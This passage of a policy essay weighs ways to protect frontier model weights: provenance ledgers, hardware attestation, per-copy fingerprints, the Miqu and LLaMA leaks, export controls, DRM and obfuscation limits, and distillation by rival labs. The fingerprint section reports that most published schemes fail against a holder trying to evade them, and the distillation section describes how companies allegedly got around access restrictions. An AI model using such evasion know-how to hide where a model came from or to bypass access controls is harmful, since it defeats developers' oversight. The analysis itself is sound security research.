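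Liu and Tsai could assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion. The source weights and any calibration data were available for 148, but no repository described the software environment its publisher had used. Liu and Tsai then attempted the conversion for four repositories. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the main quantized files. When they added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used in each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Better record-keeping could therefore fix much of this problem. Debian, a free operating system, has made more than 96 per cent of its packages reproducible in this way after a decade of work.

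### Records signed by the hardware

Attestation can replace the fine-tuner's word with a statement from the processor. In *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), protected hardware runs the fine-tuning or quantization, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a statement linking them. The hospital could then prove that a particular training program produced model e58d from model 3fa9, without showing anyone its medical notes.

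Training data is hard to check because it is often too large for protected memory and training programs read it in random order. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a type of hash that gives the same result whatever the order of the records, so the hardware can check each record as the program reads it. Their prototype, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, added less than 11 per cent overhead to common operations, which seems low enough for commercial use. However, the signed statement is only as trustworthy as the chips, and they exclude physical attacks on the chips from their analysis.

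Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, proposed collecting records of this kind at every stage from data preparation to deployment. They built a prototype at Intel and tested it by fine-tuning two fairly small models. Atlas is designed to catch a cloud company that tampers with a model, or a developer who misdescribes how it was made. It does not address users who reconstruct a model by querying it. If a thief copied finished weights to an ordinary computer, the ledger in a system like Atlas or PAL*M would not record the copy.

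### Why the books always balance

This is the main objection to ledgers, and a comparison with nuclear material makes it clearer. Gomes, whose hardware proposals would let weights circulate under conditions, also wants provenance registries and an international body with a role similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Gomes says the two bodies would be analogous but not identical. One difference is that nuclear inspectors can find a theft that nobody has recorded, because they can compare the books with the stock:

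missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 88, someone has to explain the other two. The thief made no entry, but the plutonium is gone from the store. (The method has limits, since small measurement errors can add up to kilograms at a plant that handles tonnes. Inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.)

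The same sum does not work for weights. If the hospital starts the year with one copy, receives none, sends none out and still has one at the end, the sum shows zero copies missing. It would also show zero if an employee had made a hundred copies overnight. An auditor could discover that the hospital had lost or altered its registered copy, but could not find an extra copy by counting the registered ones.

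Chips are easier to count than copies of model weights, which is one argument for Gomes's emphasis on hardware. A regulator can compare the number of approved chips with the number a manufacturer has sold. That comparison does not show whether a readable copy of the weights exists on a machine outside the system.

### Marks that identify the holder

Supporters of tracing reply that an unrecorded copy still contains evidence of where it came from. If the bank's copy leaks unchanged, its hash matches entry 3. Tracing an altered copy requires a fingerprint.

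To tell the hospital's copy from the bank's, the developer has to plant a different fingerprint in each, because both would inherit the same natural fingerprint from the base model. A common method is to train a copy to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspect offers the model as an online service, an investigator can ask the question without seeing the weights.

Several questions give much stronger evidence than one. If an unrelated model had an independent 1 per cent chance of giving each of five planted answers, its chance of giving all five would be one in ten billion. If the developer used a different set of questions for each customer, it could also tell whose copy it had found.

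Oesch, Weber and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2026) draw the same distinction in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, for models on drones, medical sensors and other small devices. A watermark shared by every copy shows which vendor made the model, but only a different mark on each device can show which device leaked it. The paper says that these marks must survive fine-tuning, distillation and pruning (the removal of less useful weights), and that they must withstand attackers who compare several copies, without implicating innocent devices. A false match in the ledger could lead the developer to blame the hospital for the bank's leak.

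Tracing has already settled at least one dispute about a model's origins. In 2024 a group released Llama3-V without saying that it derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, recount how members of the public questioned the model, recognised its source and pressured the group into withdrawing it. The evidence was more effective than it would be against an anonymous thief because the group had published under its own name and had a reputation to protect.

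Cheng and colleagues propose using a system called OML 1.0 until fully locked models are possible. Holders would have a financial reason to comply because they would put up collateral, which they could lose if a fingerprint revealed unauthorised use. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security", since the owner finds out after the event. The arrangement suits a business that has signed a contract, but an intruder would have no deposit to lose.

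### How well the marks survive

Designers of fingerprints have mostly tested them against ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning on unrelated data, quantization and merging with another model. Many report that their marks survive. These results are relevant to the hospital, which fine-tunes its copy without trying to hide where it came from. They are weak evidence that a mark would survive a holder's attempt to remove it.

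Nasery and colleagues tested ten published schemes against a holder of that kind, who had the marked weights, knew how the scheme worked but not its secret questions, and sold access to the model online. The owner could check for the mark only by asking the model questions. For eight of the schemes, every check failed to find the mark. For a ninth, EditMF, 94 per cent of checks failed, and for the tenth, a watermark called DSWatermark, 65 per cent failed. The models lost little of their ability on four standard benchmarks.

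The gap between 65 and 94 per cent matters a great deal in practice. If the checks were independent and one match were enough, an owner who asked 20 questions would miss the DSWatermark about once in 5,500 attempts, but would miss the EditMF mark 29 per cent of the time. A cautious owner would want several matches before accusing anyone, and so would miss both marks more often than this. Asking more questions would not have helped with the other eight schemes.

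Four of the five authors also worked on OML, which depends on fingerprints. They had no obvious reason to want fingerprints to fail, so their result is more convincing.

The result is limited, however, because the owner never saw the weights. If someone posts the file on a public site, an investigator can examine it directly. This case is important because the LLaMA weights spread that way. Nasery and colleagues list several methods for examining weights directly but did not test them. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes removing a fingerprint by further training from evading it by changing how the model runs. Evasion leaves the weights unchanged, so police who seized the server might still find a mark inside them.

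Tracing also depends on someone finding the copy. Oesch and colleagues note that a mark cannot prevent private use of a stolen model. If a company or government ran the weights on its own machines and kept the outputs private, the owner would have no file to examine or service to query.

### The Miqu leak

The weights that leaked from Mistral in January 2024 contained a mark. Mistral had wanted to offer selected customers a model quickly, so it trained one from Meta's Llama 2 and gave them early access. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face on about 28 January. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark.

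Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said the file was a quantized and watermarked version of an old model.

This case shows that a company was already marking the weights it shared in early 2024, but it is weak evidence that the mark worked. Supporters of per-copy marks could cite it as a success because the model had a watermark and Mistral quickly learned where the leak had come from. However, Mensch did not say that the watermark had identified the customer, or even that each customer's copy had a different one. With only a few customers, Mistral might have found the source by asking them.

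The watermark did not keep the model from spreading. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mistral appeared to have no plans to have the file removed. Mensch suggested in a comment on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". By then another user had produced an unquantized version for others to build on. Neither account mentions a penalty for the employee or the customer, so it is hard to say whether the episode would have made other holders more careful.

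### Custody records in export law

Governments have started to require permission to export some model weights. A ledger could help a developer show which version it sent, who received it and whether a later model descends from a controlled one.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. According to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), the department reasoned that sending advanced models abroad, even to buyers in allied countries, made it more likely that countries of concern, such as China, would obtain them. This concern is about transfers after the first sale, and a record of them would at least have shown regulators where the approved copies were supposed to be.

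The department withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the department did not formally repeal it until late 2026.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). To comply with an order like that, a company needs to know which of its staff can reach the weights as well as which customers have them. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that the department ended the controls on 30 June.

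The legal basis was uncertain. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unlikely that the department could have relied on an export category for weights, because the category was a Biden administration plan.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators will therefore need good records of who uses their machines, whichever models those customers run.

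China published a draft of its own on 16 October 2026 that would add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

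AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not when foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of publication, and the consultation closed on 15 November.

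Several of these distinctions depend on a model's history. A Chinese developer might have to show that it had not used sensitive data, or that a model's technology was already public before the rules applied. A signed and dated log entry would be good evidence of a public release but weaker evidence about training data, because the developer would be vouching for itself. An official might reasonably ask for a hardware-signed record or an independent audit.

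Records could also matter in criminal cases. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law. Prosecutors who relied on a mark to identify the source of a leak would need to know how often such marks point to the wrong holder. Nasery and colleagues measured how often marks went undetected, which is a different error.

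## The case that copy protection always leaks

Hardware binding has to work for every holder of the weights, because a single unprotected copy can supply anyone who wants one. Critics of digital rights management (DRM), the technical copy protection on films, music, books, games and software, have made this argument for more than twenty years. How strongly it applies to model weights depends mainly on how many people hold them.

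### The darknet argument

The best-known version dates from 2002, when Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, studied how people share digital works without permission. They used "darknet" for all the ways of doing this, from discs that friends pass around to file-sharing networks. They made three assumptions:

1. Some users of any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
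2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

Suppose a million people buy a protected film, and ten of them, or one in 100,000, can remove the protection. If just one of those ten shares an unprotected copy, and the number of copies doubles every day, about a million copies will exist after 20 days. The other 999,990 buyers can then get an unprotected copy without having to remove the protection themselves.

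Biddle and colleagues concluded that any protection system will leak popular works. All four worked for Microsoft, which had invested heavily in DRM according to Doctorow's *Microsoft Research DRM Talk* (2008), so they had no obvious commercial reason to reach this conclusion.

Doctorow, a writer and campaigner who gave the talk to Microsoft staff in 2004, traced the weakness to the way DRM uses encryption. Encryption normally protects a sender and a receiver from a third person who lacks the key. But when a studio sells a DVD, the receiver is also the person it wants to stop from copying the film. The studio has to give the buyer the encrypted film, the means of decrypting it and the key, or the disc will not play.

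A developer who sends encrypted weights to a customer's server faces the same difficulty. Whether hardware binding overcomes it depends on how well the chip protects its key from someone with physical access to the chip.

Schneier (2001) explained in *CRYPTO-GRAM, May 15, 2001* that copy protection would fail even if it stopped 99.9 per cent of hackers, because the one in a thousand who can break it can write a program to do so, which anyone can then download and use. A bank can reasonably rely on a safe with the same success rate, since it may never face a burglar who can open it.

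Biddle and colleagues called this problem "break once, break everywhere". Designers can reduce it by giving each machine its own key, so that breaking one machine does not help an attacker break the next. This is less useful for protecting a model, because every approved machine holds essentially the same weights, and a thief who extracts them from one machine has no need to attack another. Separate keys would still protect later models if the developer stopped sending those models to the compromised machine.

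### Secrets that few people hold

Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to works distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. They excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which usually have few holders. The weights of a closed model are an industrial secret, so the darknet argument does not show that they must leak. It applies much better to a model that a developer ships to many customers.

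Biddle and colleagues also accepted that protection can work when copies spread slowly. If people share only within small, isolated groups, even systems with a "break once, break everywhere" weakness are "highly effective". They were less worried about goods sold to companies, because most companies try to obey the law and police their own networks. This helps a developer whose customers are hospitals and banks, although a dishonest employee remains a risk.

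A sharing network also depends on people having devices that can play or run the files. Almost any computer can play a film, but a frontier model can need a terabyte or more of fast memory, so few people could run a stolen copy at home. That may not limit its use much, because one company with enough chips could run the model and sell its answers to others.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

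Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, and that one holder's leak has no effect on another's. The chance that a particular holder does not leak is 0.99. For n holders:

chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The table compares this with a case in which better security has cut each holder's risk to 0.1 per cent.

| Number of holders | Chance of a leak at 1% each | Chance of a leak at 0.1% each |
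|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A developer that makes each holder ten times less likely to leak the weights, but allows ten times as many holders, faces about the same overall risk as before. The risk also accumulates over time, so five holders that each have a 1 per cent yearly risk of a leak have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one leak over ten years.

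The risk per holder in these figures is invented, and the assumption that holders leak independently may be wrong. If all the holders use the same chip, one flaw could expose them all at once. For a fixed risk per holder, leaks that happen together make a year without any leak more likely than the table suggests, but a shared flaw would probably also raise every holder's risk. Holders also differ in how careful they are, and an attacker can look for the least careful.

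There may be far more holders of the weights than licences. If 200 employees of one customer can each copy the file, that customer is closer to 200 holders than to one. This is another reason to give most staff an interface instead of the weights.

### LLaMA, a model with many holders

Meta (2023) invited universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories around the world to apply for access to LLaMA, and said it would decide on each application individually. The weights became public when someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the model was soon available through several torrents, which let users download pieces of a file from one another. Someone even asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own GitHub page.

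All three darknet assumptions held. Approved researchers had files they could copy, many other people wanted the files, and fast connections were common. At two bytes per weight, the largest version, with 65 billion weights, takes up 130 gigabytes. The smallest takes up 14 gigabytes and would fit on a cheap memory stick.

In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They called the leak regrettable but predictable, and asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering access through an interface or on its own machines instead. Estimating a leak rate per holder would require the number of approved researchers.

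A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the leak had left Meta "in the worst place of all". The general public still had little access to the model, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

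The LLaMA leak is good evidence that weights can spread quickly when many people hold readable copies. It is little help in judging how well a copy limit would work, because Meta did not use one. The Mistral leak also came from an outside holder. Both cases fit the argument that leaks become more likely as more people hold copies, but two cases are too few to estimate a leak rate.

### What the theory of obfuscation rules out

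Some sceptics argue that copy protection is impossible in principle, and for software alone they are right. Anyone can copy every bit of a program and its data, and an identical computer will run the copy in the same way. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) therefore describes copy protection as "trivially impossible" without quantum technology.

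Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how. An obfuscated program is as easy to copy as any other, but obfuscation could stop a user from finding and removing a licence check.

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) prove that no method of obfuscation can meet their demanding standard for every program. The standard is that someone with the obfuscated program should learn nothing from it beyond what they could learn by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. The paper is the full version of a proof they first published in 2001.

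The proof uses programs built to defeat any obfuscator. Roughly speaking, such a program reveals its secret when given a working copy of itself as input. Anyone who holds the program has such a copy, however thoroughly it has been scrambled, but someone who can only query the program does not.

Barak and colleagues extended the result to obfuscators that only approximately preserve what a program does. Under widely accepted mathematical assumptions, the result also covers some very simple programs made of a few layers of units that each add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. These programs resemble small neural networks, so restricting obfuscation to simple networks would not avoid the problem.

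The result rules out a universal method of obfuscation, but it does not show that every program cannot be obfuscated. Barak and colleagues called their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and left open whether obfuscation might work for some useful class of programs, so their proof does not settle whether it could work for language models.

It also leaves room for weaker standards, including indistinguishability obfuscation, which Cheng and colleagues hope to use for locked models. Barak (2016) recounts in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* that an early attempt turned a circuit of 16 simple logic gates into 31 gigabytes. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) later gave the theory a much firmer basis in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*. Schneier (2020) welcomed the advance in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* but said that fairly simple calculations would still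 take several days.

It is unclear how long such schemes would stay secure. The constructions with well-founded assumptions would not withstand quantum computers, according to *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025). Researchers have proposed replacements based on lattices, but these rely on new assumptions, many of which are known to be broken (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025).

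The practical gap is also very large. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of an Ethereum Foundation team, lists obfuscation for inputs of at least 64 bits among its 2026 goals. Sixty-four bits hold eight characters of ordinary English text, whereas people routinely give language models whole documents.

### Programs that run only once

A developer might instead try to limit how often someone can use a model. The extreme case is a one-time program, which a user can run only once, on an input of their choice. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary computers cannot enforce this limit without trusted hardware, because the user could copy the program before running it.

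According to *Quantum one-time programs* (Broadbent and Gutoski, 2012), suitable hardware can turn any function into a program that works on only one input. The hardware consists of devices called one-time memories. Each holds two secret values and lets the user read one, after which the other is lost. In the basic design, the user needs one device for each bit of the input and reads one value if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. The chosen values unlock the program for that input only. A question of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would use up 8,000 devices.

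Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, but Broadbent and Gutoski proved that this is not enough to replace such devices. *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC0 Adversaries* (2025) explains why for programs that have a fixed answer to each input. With good enough equipment, a user can read the answer, reverse the computation and recover the original program to use again.

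Weaker forms of copy protection remain possible. *Quantum advantage for probabilistic one-time programs* (2017) reports experiments that use single particles of light to run one-time programs with some chance of a wrong answer. Gupte and colleagues found versions that work for certain functions with random outputs. Language models often choose their words partly at random, but the input normally determines the scores behind those choices, so it is not clear that these methods would protect the model.

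None of this rules out a usage limit that relies on trusted hardware. The metered licences and one-way counters proposed for AI chips would do a similar job without using up a device for every bit.

### Quantum copy protection

Unlike a one-time program, which limits use, quantum copy protection would limit only copying. The customer would receive the program as a quantum state and could run it repeatedly, but could not turn it into two working programs. Aaronson's *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011) sets out the idea and explains why no scheme can protect a function that a customer can learn by studying its inputs and outputs. The customer can write an ordinary program that does the same thing and copy that.

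*New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) describes a result by Ananth and La Placa which shows, under certain assumptions, that some contrived programs are impossible to protect even though nobody can learn them in this way. This rules out a universal scheme, but researchers can still look for schemes that protect particular functions.

*More is Less* (2026) is a recent example. It aims to ensure that someone with k copies of a protected program cannot produce k + 1 good ones, which is almost exactly what a copy limit is supposed to achieve. The scheme covers only functions that nobody can learn by querying them, and it relies on an idealised black box that everyone can use but nobody can open.

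Ananth and La Placa also proposed a weaker alternative, secure software leasing. According to *Uncloneable Cryptography* (2022), this scheme reveals the software completely but lets honest users detect a pirated copy. Like a provenance ledger, it would not stop a thief from using the copy.

Developers cannot use these schemes today because a customer would need a quantum computer that can store and run the protected model. It is also uncertain whether a language model counts as learnable. If a rival can reproduce most of its abilities from its answers, even a perfect limit on copies would protect only part of the model's value.

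### The case for imperfect locks

Supporters of hardware binding can accept all these proofs, because none of them rules out hardware that keeps a secret from its owner. They can also argue that an imperfect control can still be useful. Bruce Boyden, a lawyer who had represented entertainment companies, defended DRM this way in 2006, pointing out that people lock their doors even though burglars can pick most house locks. He was replying to Princeton CITP's *DRM Wars*, a post by the computer scientist Edward Felten, who had called the claim that DRM reduces file sharing "bunk".

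Another commenter, Bryan Feir, replied that the best burglar in the world will probably never visit a particular house, whereas a file's protection fails once a single person who can break it gets a copy. Doctorow had made a similar objection to the idea of DRM as a "speedbump", arguing that most people never encounter the protection because they can search for a copy from which someone else has removed it.

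These replies are convincing for a popular film or a model like LLaMA, but less so when five organisations hold the weights and no unprotected copy is circulating. Every thief then has to defeat the protection or find a holder who will help, so making theft harder reduces the number of people who can succeed.

Delay can also be valuable. Boyden argued that a system that went unbroken for 10 or 20 years would be good enough, because media formats change about that often. Even Schneier, in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, allowed that secure hardware might slow professionals down "by a few years", although he thought technology could not stop them in the end. A few years could cover most of a frontier model's commercial life. The benefit is less certain for misuse, because a model that can help an attacker today may still help one in five years. In that case, the benefit depends on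 whether defenders use the time to prepare.

In the worked example, 100 holders each have a 1 per cent yearly risk of a leak, so the first leak would come after about one year on average. If hardware binding cut each holder's risk to 0.1 per cent, the average would rise to about ten years. That would be a large gain, even though a leak would still be likely eventually. Felten replied to Boyden that the burden of proof lies with those who claim security. Supporters of hardware binding would therefore need evidence that it reduces the risk by anything close to this much, especially against the attackers who most want the weights.

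## The case that capability spreads without the weights

A developer could keep every copy of its weights secure and still see a rival release a model nearly as good. Some critics of copy limits therefore think developers are guarding the wrong thing. A rival can learn much of what a model does from its answers, and open-weight models tend to match closed ones within months. Restricting access may also push users towards services that nobody supervises.

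### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the answers. The student predicts each token of an answer in turn, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's token more likely. The error on one token is:

loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

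Suppose the teacher model outputs "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. If the student model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. After training raises that probability to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05.

During distillation, the teacher's weights stay on its developer's servers. The student can have a different size and architecture, and comparing hashes would reveal no connection between the two models.

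Student models learn more from detailed answers. If the developer also returned a score for every possible token, the student would learn that the teacher scored "Sydney" second and how close that score was to the top one. This is one reason to limit the detail in a secure weight module's answers. Worked solutions also help, because they show the method as well as the result.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

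### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on a very large scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly got around regional restrictions through resellers and grey-market intermediaries. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say it has become the core of how these companies build models. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

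Some details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out on 29 September 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group. R1 came out in early 2025, before most of the listed models. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download, so Moonshot did not need an intermediary to use it. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a good reason to want to see the underlying records.

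DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry addressed none of the specific allegations, and that the companies were not publicly known to have addressed them either.

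Moonshot employee Randy Xian had answered an earlier version of the accusation in July, after a White House adviser said the company had distilled Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Xian joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Several AI experts also complained that the officials had offered no evidence.

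Xian's point is weaker than it looks. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) was already using a test score for Fable 5 on 17 June, so at least some outsiders had access to it before July. Moonshot also would not have had to train the whole model in that time, since a developer can add a teacher's answers in the last stages of training. Still, a few weeks is a short time, which makes it less likely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5 in particular.

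On 30 September, OpenAI too accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

### How much ability the student gains

White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The match may be only apparent. A distilled model is trained on the kinds of questions that someone thought to ask the original model, so it could do well on familiar tests and worse on unfamiliar work.

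*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives some support to this idea. On public benchmarks, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones. On private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, they were 8 to 10 months behind. Distillation could produce that difference, but so could tuning models for well-known tests.

Costs are similarly ambiguous. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5 the previous August. The two models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's general index, at 148 and 150. Moonshot may have saved computation by learning from American models, or it may have benefited from five more months of progress in training methods. (Epoch AI also labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.)

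A few billion tokens of distilled data could matter even though they are a tiny share of the trillions on which leading models train. Developers use far less data in the final stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions, write software and reason through problems. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used distilled data for these purposes.

If Chinese developers depend on distillation, they should find it hard to overtake the models they learn from. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, drew this conclusion on the day of the advisory, when he said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us". The lag is consistent with his view, but having fewer advanced chips would also put these companies behind. A student model can also surpass its teacher through further training, for instance on problems where software can check the answer. Some of the researchers Shen cites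 credited K3 with technical innovations of its own.

### Whether companies can slow it down

A developer that keeps its weights private has one advantage over distillers, who must collect every answer from a service it controls. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, and to share information with cloud providers and other developers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that those answers are less useful for training.

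Accounts used for distillation are hard to find. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to prompt Claude more than 16 million times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). That averages about 670 prompts per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. A prompt limit low enough to stop those accounts would also stop many paying customers.

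Charging for answers would not deter a well-funded company either. If the 16 million answers had averaged 1,000 tokens each and the price had been $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $240,000. RAND's figure for training GPT-4 was $78 million. A distiller still has to pay to train its own model, but the teacher's answers are cheap by comparison.

Altered answers might work better, because the student would learn the errors along with everything else. But a company could misjudge an account and give an honest customer worse answers without saying so. The agencies also report that Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they receive to detect such measures. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the US government's earlier plan to counter distillation would worry Chinese laboratories much.

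These measures can at least make distillation slower and less reliable, but only while the weights are secure. Someone who had stolen the weights could ask unlimited questions and see the score for every token, and nobody could cut off their access or alter the answers. A developer that wants to limit distillation therefore has to protect the weights first, which is a serious problem for the claim that guarding weights protects the wrong thing.

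### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how much earlier a closed model first matched the open model's score. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released just before Gemini 3 Pro, scored only 149.7, so K2.6 was about five months behind.

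A single comparison like this is unreliable. The margin of error on K2.6's score runs from about 148 to 159, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days later. Averages over several models are more informative.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's measurements of the gap between open and closed models. The most recent measurement covers cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured the gap on cybersecurity tasks, using short exercises and longer simulated attacks on networks. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the short exercises, but only as well as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the simulated attacks.

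| Measured by | Date | Ability tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General index from Artificial Analysis | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
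| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The general figures are older than Kimi K3, so they may not describe the gap at the end of 2026. The cybersecurity figures don't establish a trend, because the two organisations used different tests. AISI itself had estimated a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, which suggests the gap narrowed in the first half of the year.

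In late September, according to Ruberry, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. If Anthropic meant the Mythos Preview of April 2026, its warning is roughly consistent with the lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI measured for GLM-5.3.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, the same as a closed model 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

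### The American debate over open weights

US policy has so far concentrated on closed models. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would have required export licences only for closed weights. The White House now has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but as of August 2026 it did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

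A US ban on publishing weights would not cover the strongest open models, because Chinese companies make them. In Epoch AI's data from May, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored almost 11 points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released the previous August. The government could discourage American companies from hosting or using Chinese models, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

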